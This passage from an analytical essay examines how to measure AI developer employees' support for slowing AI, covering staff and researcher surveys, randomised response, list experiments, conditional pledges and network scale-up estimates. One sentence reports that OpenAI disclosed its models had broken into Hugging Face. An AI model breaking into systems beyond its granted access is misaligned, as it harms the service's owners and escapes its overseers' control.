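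None of these figures measures latent support for slowing down among a large developer's staff. Most of the results also concern how dangerous respondents think AI is, not whether they support any remedy.

### Small surveys of safety staff

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He sent two questions to its research team, to people who had recently left OpenAI, and, through a contact at each, to OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations. He asked how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30% respectively.

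The answers tell us little about any one employer, because Bensinger published them by organisation only as coloured points on a chart. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer, and 17 of the 44 named none, so nobody can weight the answers properly. The denominator for the response rate is also rough. At OpenAI, his contact posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, asked only people who fitted the description to reply, and guessed how many members fitted it.

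The survey went to people who already worked on AI risk, which is like surveying a company's safety team and leaving out everyone else. Some respondents may also have known that Bensinger considered the risk high. Even so, they were less worried than he had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a similar disaster, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did.

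He also noticed that people who gave high probabilities were much more likely to leave substantial comments. If the same is true of the July letter, its 70 public comments make the signers look more worried than they are.

At Conjecture, the median chance of extinction rose from 70% to 80% when the question also covered people misusing AI. The staff were extremely worried, but so was the company's founder, and he hired people to work on the problem. A reader raised this objection when the results came out, adding that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. Staff numbers, the technology and probably opinions have changed too much since then to use either survey as an estimate for 2026.

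### Surveys of researchers at large

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 wave, the latest with published results. That wave predates 2025, so it can't show how researchers reacted to anything in the past year.

The extinction question in 2023 asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four similar questions, each worded differently, got medians of 5% in three cases and 10% in the other. The exact wording therefore mattered less here than it did for automation.

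Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the framing of the whole survey. He declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task. He thinks the survey should have analysed the risks carefully instead of asking how much people should worry. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

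Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is worth finding out whether most researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is reasonable, and the extinction question quoted above does not require anyone to assume that such machines will exist, so a sceptic could answer 0%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because two people who both say 5% may be imagining different events.

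Weighting also can't correct for refusals like Dietterich's. He stayed out because of his views on the subject, so counting other senior academics more heavily would not make up for the loss of his views. Nobody knows how many others did the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about age or region but doesn't show whether sceptics were as likely to respond as people worried about risk. According to one participant in an online debate about the survey, the largest differences in response rate were about 1.5 to 1, for instance between academics and people in industry. He thought it implausible that views about risk had a larger effect than that, given the neutral invitation.

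He may well be right, but he is making an assumption about the people who did not answer. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. The response rate was 15%, so the share of all invited researchers who would have given 5% or more could be from about 8% to 93%.

Experts disagree about the direction of the error. Field suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to answer his survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people optimistic about AI's potential. Both could be right, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may be unusually excited, unusually afraid or both.

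### What industry researchers think

These surveys would be more informative about developers' staff if they separated industry respondents from academics. Even a good breakdown would be a weak substitute for surveying the staff directly, because "industry" includes people who build recommendation systems for shops as well as those who train the largest models.

Field's survey has such a split, but the industry group made up only 16.3% of respondents, and his percentages and averages fit a group of just 14 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry respondents averaged 3.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. The difference between industry and academics would disappear if two or three people in industry changed their minds. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship he was also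 taking part in, so their share of the sample depends on his contacts.

The October 2026 survey came after the July letter. Of the 103 respondents, 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, Playtech reports. Even a random sample this small would have a margin of error of almost 10 points, and there is no sign that this one was random.

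A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This may be the same survey. If so, "nearly 40%" and "more than half" are both accurate, and the difference is the respondents who want to stop development.

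Interviews can reveal the reasons behind such answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers disagreed about remedies, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem. It would be wrong to report 20 out of 25 as "80% of researchers", but a survey writer could use the interviews to choose which remedies to ask about.

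### The whistleblower group's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, has tried to survey AI developers' own staff. Its 2026 survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The survey has a five-minute main part and an optional ten-minute extension. Coventry University's ethics board has approved the questions.

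The survey covers whether staff know of concerns someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. AIWI wants to use the results for its own strategy and for research, and says it won't compare or rank companies. It promises a report but does not appear to have published one. Even when it does, the answers will probably reveal more about fear of speaking than about support for pacing AI. That could still help in interpreting petitions, since fear affects what share of supporters sign.

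AIWI checks that respondents are genuine by considering where they found the survey, looking for odd patterns in how they complete it, and asking trivial questions that only someone inside the industry should be able to answer. It then removes contradictory responses. These checks would catch a casual impostor, but a former employee could pass them. The checks also don't provide a list of invited staff, so the report may have no meaningful response rate.

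The survey doesn't require respondents to name their employer. This protects them, but if many leave it blank, AIWI won't be able to weight the results by company. On the survey page, AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but later says it monitors metadata on survey completion. The monitoring may cover only timings that can't identify anyone, but a nervous employee who reads both statements could decide that responding is too risky.

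### Why lab staff are hard to survey

In 2025, AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which five of the six it examined did not do, according to *Call on AI Companies*. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that the letter came even though his group had offered to help the company (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

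According to Transformer, the campaign also asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, but The Information mentions only the request to companies. The letter is therefore not clear evidence that a developer tried to stop a survey. Still, any outsider who contacts staff about safety should expect scrutiny from lawyers, and even a weak legal threat may be expensive for a small organisation.

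Managers could make a survey much easier by supplying a staff list, but they have reasons to refuse. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public within a year. A published figure for how many employees are alarmed could worry investors. Employees who own shares might hesitate to take part for the same reason.

An organiser who can't get a list could recruit staff quickly through private chats about AI risk, but the members are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey would have the same weakness as Bensinger's. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, for example, employees of several companies discussed his warnings in encrypted chats, as well as in office channels and at private dinners.

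Staff opinion may also change too quickly for a slow survey. The Irish Times reports that staff became more worried in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A survey open from June to September would mix answers from before and after the disclosure. It is better to collect answers within two or three weeks and publish the dates.

### Project Maven as a check on petitions

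In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, and the company later announced it wouldn't renew the contract. Observers could easily have concluded that people who work on AI did not want to work for the military.

Two years later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of about 160 AI professionals in the United States. More than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, and about a quarter felt negative.

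The two results are compatible. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so roughly 4% signed the letter. If a quarter of employees had opposed the work, about one opponent in seven would have signed, which is plausible for a letter that criticised their employer. A petition can be large enough to change a company's policy even when most staff don't share its view.

It is unclear whether that happened at Google, because the survey covered different people and asked a different question. It covered AI professionals at many companies, while many Google employees did not work on AI. The letter was about one contract and a lasting ban on building technology for war, but the survey asked about Pentagon-funded work more broadly. A person could welcome a disaster-relief project but refuse to help with drones. Many respondents were neutral rather than supportive, and Google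 had already withdrawn from Maven by the time they answered. A fair test would have been to ask a random sample of Google staff about the letter's demands in spring 2018.

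## Questions that hide each person's answer

Even a random sample of Google staff in 2018 might not have told a surveyor what they thought of a contract their managers had signed. Survey researchers have developed methods that make each answer ambiguous, so that nobody, including the surveyor, can work out what a particular person thinks. The surveyor can still estimate the opinion of the whole group, but much less precisely.

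### Why a promise of anonymity may not be enough

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold: they have someone in mind who might care what they say, and they believe that this person could learn or guess their answer, prefers a particular one, and could make them suffer for giving another. That person may be the interviewer, a neighbour, the police or an employer.

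An employee who answers on a company laptop may easily doubt that her answer is private. Her employer may record the sites she visits or what appears on her screen, and she usually can't check. A surveyor can promise not to store her name but can't promise that the laptop is unmonitored. In a team of six, her job title and length of service could be enough to identify her even without a recording. If she doesn't believe the surveyor's promise, she may give a guarded answer even when the survey is secure.

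The four conditions also help show which questions need extra protection. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their staff had little reason to hide support for it, and some may have had reason to exaggerate it. A question about whether managers ignore safety warnings probably meets all four at any company.

### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner proposed letting chance decide which question a person answers. The interviewee spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to one of two groups with known probabilities, and she says only whether it points to the group she belongs to.

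A survey of AI staff could do the same with two opposite statements, "I agree that the government should support work on pacing tools" and "I do not agree that it should". Each respondent looks at the last digit of a banknote's serial number. If it is 0 to 6, she answers "yes" or "no" to the first statement, and otherwise to the second. She never reveals the digit. Software that records her screen would capture her answer but not the banknote, so the recording would not show which statement she answered.

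Let *p* be latent support and *q* the chance of getting the direct statement. Then

share who say yes = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The first term covers supporters who got the direct statement, and the second covers everyone else who got its opposite. Solving for support gives

*p* = (share who say yes − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1).

With the banknote, *q* is 0.7. If 46% of respondents say yes (an invented figure), support is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 40%.

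With 400 respondents, the standard error of this estimate is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The share who say yes also has a standard error of about 2.5 points, but dividing by 0.40 to get the estimate multiplies that error by 2.5.

A different *q* would give more privacy or more precision. The table assumes 40% support and 400 respondents.

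| Chance of the direct statement | Chance that someone who says yes agrees | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| 70% | 61% | 6 points |
| 80% | 73% | 4 points |
| 90% | 86% | 3 points |
| 100% (a direct question) | 100% | 2.5 points |

At 50%, a "yes" would reveal nothing about the person, and the survey would reveal nothing about the group.

Whether the extra privacy is worth the lost precision depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Warner considered a case with 1,000 respondents, 60% of whom belong to a group. If one in ten members denies belonging when asked directly, the direct estimate is on average 6 percentage points too low. Randomised response with *q* at 0.7 then has 40% of the direct estimate's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth). But lies in opposite directions can cancel out. If the population is evenly split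 and a tenth of each side lies, the direct estimate is right on average, and the randomised one has more than six times its mean squared error. This could matter at a company where some supporters keep quiet and some sceptics pretend to agree with their boss.

These comparisons assume that everyone tells the truth once the spinner protects them, and calculations can't settle whether people do.

### List experiments

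In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. The organisers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements about office life, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Because the groups are random, they should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share of respondents who agree with the sensitive statement.

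Suppose the average count is 1.9 in the group that doesn't see the sensitive statement and 2.3 in the group that does. The difference is 0.4, so estimated support is 40%. If each group has 200 people and the counts in each have a variance of 1, the standard error is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 20% to 60%. The range is this wide because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and everyone's opinions about office life add unrelated variation to the counts.

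The method doesn't protect people who agree with every statement or with none. An employee who sees five statements and answers "5" reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one, and an answer of "0" reveals that she doesn't. A nervous supporter who agrees with all five may say "4" instead. If 5% of the people who see the longer list do this, that group's average answer falls from 2.3 to 2.25, and estimated support falls from 40% to 35%.

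Organisers can make such counts rarer by including one statement that almost everyone accepts, one that almost everyone rejects, and two that the same person is unlikely to agree with both of. They can reduce the random error by giving every respondent two different lists, with the sensitive statement added to the first list for half the respondents and to the second for the rest. Blair and colleagues report that this roughly halves the variance, which would cut the standard error in the example from 10 points to about 7.

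### A test against a real vote

Researchers can rarely check these methods because they seldom know the true answer. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, examines a case where the true answer was known. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose it, but 57.6% of voters voted against it.

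The researchers conducted a telephone survey of 2,655 people who, according to state records, had voted in that election. The respondents lived in 19 counties where 65% of voters had opposed the amendment. Most of them answered one or two indirect questions and then a direct one. The researchers compared the results with the official count in each county.

| Method | Did not answer | Average estimate of the "no" vote |
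|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | 24 points too low |
| List experiment | 2% | 15 points too low |
| Endorsement experiment | Under 1% | 7 points too high |
| Randomised response | 13% | 4 points too high |

In the endorsement experiment, interviewers asked respondents what they thought of the state's governor and told half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. If hearing this made people like him less, they had probably opposed the amendment. This method hides views well, but with a single question its standard error was about twice that of randomised response.

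The randomised question was simpler than Warner's. Respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Only people who had not voted for it and tossed tails should say "no", so doubling the share of "no" answers gives an estimate of the share who opposed the amendment. About 32% of those who answered said "no", which gives an estimate of 63%, close to the true 65%.

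Some respondents clearly didn't follow the instructions. All the respondents had voted, so everyone should have said "yes" when a practice question asked if they had, but about 8% said "no". When the interviewers asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the result assuming that some people had never tossed the coin, and the estimated "no" vote fell to 55%. That is 10 points too low but still much closer than the estimate from the direct question. The list experiment also failed a statistical check of its assumptions, which may partly explain why it did badly.

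The direct question probably did worse here than it usually would, because the researchers picked a vote that the polls had got badly wrong and counties where they expected many people to hide their vote.

### How much people usually hide

Blair and colleagues gathered list experiments conducted up to the end of 2017 and compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same subjects. They conclude that the bias in direct answers is typically smaller than 10 percentage points. People underreported selling their votes by about 8 points on average. The researchers were surprised to find little sign that people hid prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation.

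The largest bias was in questions about authoritarian governments, where people overstated their support by an average of 14 points. These questions are the closest parallel to a staff survey, because in both cases a powerful organisation prefers one answer and may punish people who give another. A company can't imprison its staff, so the bias in their answers is probably smaller, but it could still be several points.

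The review may underestimate how much people hide, because it measures bias by comparing direct questions with list experiments. In Mississippi, that comparison would have suggested a bias of about 9 points, but the direct question was wrong by 24. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have the true answers for most topics. They add that list experiments are too noisy to detect moderate biases reliably, and that in most cases the review's averages rule out only biases of 10 to 15 points or more.

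### Careless answers

Researchers have often assumed that when an indirect method finds more of a sensitive trait than a direct question does, the higher figure is closer to the truth. *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2020) objects that indirect methods can also produce false positives. It cites a list experiment that suggested 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore. In another survey, which used a variant of randomised response, respondents saw pairs of statements and said whether each pair matched (both true or both false). The results suggested that 8% had received a transplanted organ, although almost none of the respondents could have.

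Confused or careless respondents could produce such results. In the banknote design, people who answer at random say "yes" half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If a tenth of respondents do this, true support of 40% appears as 41%, which hardly matters. But if 5% of staff would resign over a safety concern, the same share of random answers would raise the estimate to 9.5%, almost twice the true share.

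Staff at AI developers may be better than most people at following such instructions, but education did not solve the problem in Mississippi, where 61% of graduates said their coin had landed heads. A practice question may help. Organisers can also test the method by including a statement that is true of almost nobody and checking that the estimate is close to zero.

### How large the workforce must be

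An indirect question is worth using when the bias it removes is larger than the random error it adds. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment gets closer to the truth on average only when the direct question is wrong by more than 5.5 points with 1,000 respondents, or 4 points with 2,000. By this standard, 98 of the 264 studies they reviewed were too small.

The next table shows roughly how many answers each method needs for a 95% margin of error of 10 points. It assumes 40% support and an invented response rate of 30%.

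| Method | Answers needed | Workforce needed if 30% respond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92 | 310 |
| Randomised response (*q* = 0.7) | 600 | 2,000 |
| List experiment (variance of 1) | 1,540 | 5,100 |

At the sizes in the last two rows, each indirect method also becomes more accurate than a direct question that is off by about 5 points. Randomised response is therefore worth considering at companies with at least about 2,000 employees, and a list experiment at those with at least about 5,000, or about 2,500 if it uses two lists. Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough for either method, according to LinkedIn's figures. Randomised response is more precise, but a list experiment is easier to answer and fewer people refuse to take part.

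At a smaller company, a direct question that staff can answer on their own phones is usually better. An indirect question could still be worthwhile if staff were hiding their views as much as people did in Mississippi, but the estimate would be very rough.

Indirect questions can't produce useful results for small teams, whose members may need the most protection. Even if all 30 people in a team answered the banknote question, chance differences in who got which statement would give a standard error of about 21 points. Comparing companies is difficult too. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 points.

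### Signing only if enough others do

Petition organisers can also protect employees by collecting their names in confidence and publishing them only if enough people sign. This helps those who would join a large group but don't want to be among the first.

In Granovetter's altered crowd, one person rioted and the other 99 stayed out because nobody was willing to be second. If all 100 had secretly promised to join as long as enough others did, everyone would have joined at once, because each would have had 99 companions and nobody required more than that.

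Withholding a petition's names until enough people have signed could change the result just as much. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees agree with a letter (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 20 would sign in any case, 180 would sign if at least 100 others did, and 200 would never sign. An open petition gets 20 names. If the organisers promise to publish only once they have 150 names, 200 people sign. Latent support is 40% in both cases, but an observer who assumed that supporters sign both kinds of petition at the same rate would greatly overestimate support from the conditional one.

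The choice of threshold can also hide support. If the organisers had required 250 names, the same 200 people might have signed, but the organisers would not have published the letter. Outsiders would know only that fewer than 250 had signed, if they heard about the letter at all. Organisers can avoid this by publishing the total, without names, even if it falls short, and telling signers in advance that they will do so.

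### The May 2026 pledge proposal

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, applied this idea to stopping work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that employees promise to step away for at least K months from work that makes AI more capable, if at least N employees at each leading developer make the same promise. It doesn't specify either number. Pledgers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

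The plan starts with a survey asking staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what is stopping them. If enough are willing, organisers would build a website where people pledge under their real names and prove where they work. The site would keep the names secret unless the condition was met, but would publish running totals under labels such as "Org. A: 27" and "Org B: 98". The author had not run the survey or collected any pledges, and was looking for someone else to lead the project.

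The author argues that such pledges would send a stronger message than an open letter because pledgers would be agreeing to make a sacrifice. That depends on whether they expect to have to make it. The provisional list of seven developers includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff, the author notes, may face government scrutiny as well as job loss. An American researcher who thinks too few people at those two companies will sign can make the promise at little risk. If the condition seemed achievable, each pledge would be better evidence of conviction, though fewer people might sign.

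The anonymous company labels would make it hard to estimate support. Based on the LinkedIn totals, the 98 pledgers at "Org B" would be 1.8% of Anthropic's staff but 0.9% of OpenAI's. Publishing a rounded percentage for each company would solve this, although an unusually high percentage might reveal which company it was.

The author thinks a failed pledge would still be useful as evidence that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. But it would be poor evidence that researchers aren't worried, because the post lists other reasons not to sign, including lost income, visa problems and doubt that a stoppage would achieve anything.

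The author found no safe way to check where pledgers work, and doubts that there is "a zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address". A confirmation message sent to that address passes through the employer's system. The blind codes that can protect survey respondents don't solve the problem, because these organisers need to keep the names to publish later. Checking a staff badge over a video call on a personal phone would avoid the company's email, but someone would still have to hold the list of names. If the list leaked before enough colleagues had joined, employers would learn who had promised to stop work.

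## Asking staff what their colleagues think

An engineer who would never admit her own doubts, even when a coin toss disguises her answer, may be willing to say that three of her colleagues have doubts. Surveyors can use questions about colleagues in two ways. They can ask respondents how many supporters they know, which gives an estimate of latent support that doesn't depend on supporters speaking for themselves. They can also ask respondents to guess how many colleagues agree, then compare the guesses with the real share to see how far employees misjudge their colleagues' views. These guesses are often too inaccurate to use as an estimate of support.

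### Counting known supporters

Health researchers have a similar problem with groups such as heavy drug users, who rarely identify themselves. One solution is the network scale-up method, which asks ordinary people how many members of the hidden group they know. It relies on the idea, set out in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014), that people's personal networks contain information about the size of such groups. For a workforce, the basic estimate is

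support = supporters whom respondents know among their colleagues / all colleagues they report on.

Suppose 100 employees each report on the 12 colleagues they talk to most, and they know 300 of these 1,200 colleagues to be supporters. Estimated support is then 300/1,200, or 25%.

If staff's reports about their colleagues suggest that 25% support the safety concern, that estimate is too low if some supporters have kept their views to themselves. If only 60% of supporters have told their colleagues, the 25% represents 60% of all supporters, and the corrected figure is 25% / 0.60, or about 42%. The corrected figure depends heavily on the share who have spoken. It is 31% if 80% have, and 63% if only 40% have.

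To find out how many supporters have told colleagues their views, a surveyor could ask a few dozen supporters how many of their colleagues know what they think. These supporters don't have to be a random sample of the staff. But those who agree to answer are probably more open about their views than other supporters, which would make the corrected estimate of support too low.

Openness can also change while opinion stays the same. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, more AI workers began speaking publicly about their fears. The Irish Times quoted Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, calling it "a bit of a dam break". In a scale-up survey that month, staff would probably have reported knowing more supporters than in June, even if nobody had changed their mind.

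### Teams and talkative supporters

The basic estimate also assumes that supporters are spread evenly through respondents' networks, which is probably untrue at a company. For example, if a company has 200 safety researchers, 80% of whom support a position, and 800 other employees, 20% of whom do, overall support is 32%. But if each group talks only to its own members and safety researchers make up half of the respondents, the estimate will be 50%. Choosing respondents from each group in proportion to its size removes this error.

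Even then, teammates mostly report on the same people. If the 100 respondents in the first example came from eight teams of 13, their 1,200 reports would describe only 104 employees. The margin of error on the 25% would then be at least 8 points, compared with about 2.5 points for 1,200 different people chosen at random. Picking one or two respondents from each of many teams is better. Some statistical models try to correct for clustering, but one reduced the average relative error by only 12% in simulations described in *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013).

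Estimates will also be wrong if supporters know more colleagues than other staff do, because more respondents will report on them. Suppose 10% of staff are supporters, and each appears on 24 colleagues' lists while everyone else appears on 12. Supporters will then make up about 18% of the entries, so the estimate will be too high. It will be too low if supporters are mainly junior or work from home, because fewer colleagues will list them.

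In the worst case, the reports provide almost no information. If 500 people each know one supporter, they could all mean the same well-known person or 500 different people. *Error Bounds for the Network Scale-Up Method* (2024) describes a network in which no method can distinguish a hidden group of one person from a group that includes nearly half the population. In such a network of 1,001 people, any estimate could be wrong by a factor of at least 22. The paper also shows that the error is limited when connections form at random. Real offices are somewhere in between, so anyone making an estimate should be wary if one outspoken employee could account for many of the reports.

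Memory is a smaller problem when the question covers only a few close colleagues. According to *Thirty Years of The Network Scale up Method* (2020), many studies give respondents about 30 seconds to think of everyone they know in a group, and for large groups respondents go by "feel" and round to multiples of five. An employee asked about 12 close colleagues can instead go through them one by one. She should count only those who have told her their view, because otherwise she will be guessing.

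### Asking for a view and a guess

Surveyors measure how well a group knows its own views by asking each person whether she agrees with a statement and what share of the group she thinks agrees. If 60% of a company's staff agree but the average guess is 35% (invented numbers), staff are underestimating support by an average of 25 percentage points.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used this design in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The 327 respondents had each written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, and made up about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. They said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed the share of the group that did by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The table shows some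 of the largest gaps between actual and guessed agreement.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| Researchers should give more priority to insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |

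Respondents guessed their colleagues' views more accurately on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most tasks. Fifty-eight percent agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and the guesses were about right. People who had seen colleagues argue about AGI in public probably knew that opinion was divided.

An average can be accurate even when many of the individual guesses are far off. The average guess of how many colleagues would agree that governments should regulate NLP systems was close to the actual figure of 41%, but 31% of respondents thought that fewer than one in five would agree. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, and those who were only "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points.

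The gaps may exaggerate how many people held a firm but false belief about their field. Someone with no idea what colleagues think will often guess about 50%, and so will seem to misjudge any view that is very popular or unpopular. The average guess of 47% about scaling could partly reflect this uncertainty.

The sample may also have created some of the gaps. Respondents underestimated by more than 15 points how many colleagues thought private firms had too much influence. But 73% of respondents were academics, who agreed more often than people in industry (82% compared with 58%). A sample with more industry researchers would have shown a smaller gap. The sample's makeup doesn't explain the gap on the statement about other disciplines, because 68% of industry respondents agreed with it, still well above the average guess.

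### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy found another use for paired questions in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their method can find the right answer to a factual question even when most people get it wrong. It chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) defines as the one whose share of the vote is larger than people predicted.

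A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and they expect 85% of others to say the same. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people think it is Philadelphia, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 79% for yes and 21% for no. Since 40% actually say no, far more than predicted, the method correctly chooses "no".

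Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge and the market prices of artworks, and on dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant. These questions all have correct answers, and the method works because people who know the answer can also predict other people's mistakes.

Whether the government should support work on pacing tools is not that kind of question. If 40% of staff agreed with the idea and the average guess was 25% (again invented), "agree" would be surprisingly popular. That would show that staff underestimate support, but not that most of them agree or that those who do are right. The share of staff who agree is a fact, but the method takes it from people's own answers rather than estimating it, so if supporters are afraid to answer honestly, the share will be too low.

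An earlier proposal by Prelec fits opinions better because it doesn't need a correct answer. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) notes that Prelec's 2004 proposal used people's predictions to encourage truthful answers rather than to discover a fact. Respondents earn more when their answer is more common than the group predicted, and under certain assumptions they earn the most by answering honestly. But a small payment is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks she could lose her job for an honest answer.

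### What happens when people learn the truth

The best evidence that misjudging others affects behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of 30 people from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The average man knew 15 of the other 29 people in his session, and the researchers paid for accurate guesses about their answers, but about three-quarters of the men still underestimated how many agreed.

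The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. All the men, informed or not, chose between a gift card and signing their wives up to a job-matching app. Among the uninformed men, 23% chose the app, and the share was 9 points higher among the informed men. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16% compared with 6%) and to have had an interview. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

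The men were probably not hiding their real views from the researchers. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed when asked directly, and a list experiment put the figure at 80%. A more plausible reason for the misjudgement is that the men seldom discussed the subject. In another survey, men who often discussed it with friends and relatives were nearly right about what others thought, while those who rarely did were far off.

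*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found very different patterns on questions about how mothers' work affects the family. A result for one position may therefore not hold for a closely related one.

Misjudging what others think can also discourage people from acting. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic psychology studies to test AI systems, summarises Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's research on drinking at Princeton University. Students thought others were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. In a study of 94 students' views on a ban on beer kegs, those who felt that their opinion differed from other students' were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated.

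Employees who learn that most colleagues share their concerns might likewise become more willing to sign a letter, which is why some open letters aim to create common knowledge. But nobody has shown that the Saudi result applies to AI companies, and the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms* says more research is needed on workplaces in general. Correcting beliefs could also discourage supporters. If staff thought half of their colleagues agreed and learned that only a fifth did, some supporters might keep quiet.

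### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 measurement of how well staff at the main AI developers judge one another's views. The topics AIWI lists for its staff survey don't include colleagues' opinions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but asked them about their own attitudes.

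Two projects come closer, though both study people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) regardless of where they are employed. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents generally didn't see alignment work and work on making AI more capable as mutually exclusive, but they predicted that their community would. In 2026 the research group CaML began polling the same community after noticing that people had "very different intuitions" about what the community believed (*Community polls on alignment controversies II*). CaML has promised a report comparing the poll answers with those of a panel of 15 researchers.

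Berg and his colleagues also surveyed effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. A critic commenting on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* objected that much larger surveys had found different preferences among causes, and that the most engaged members favour different causes from the rest. Respondents may therefore have judged their community's views correctly and seemed wrong only because the sample was unusual.

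### When someone says "most people here agree"

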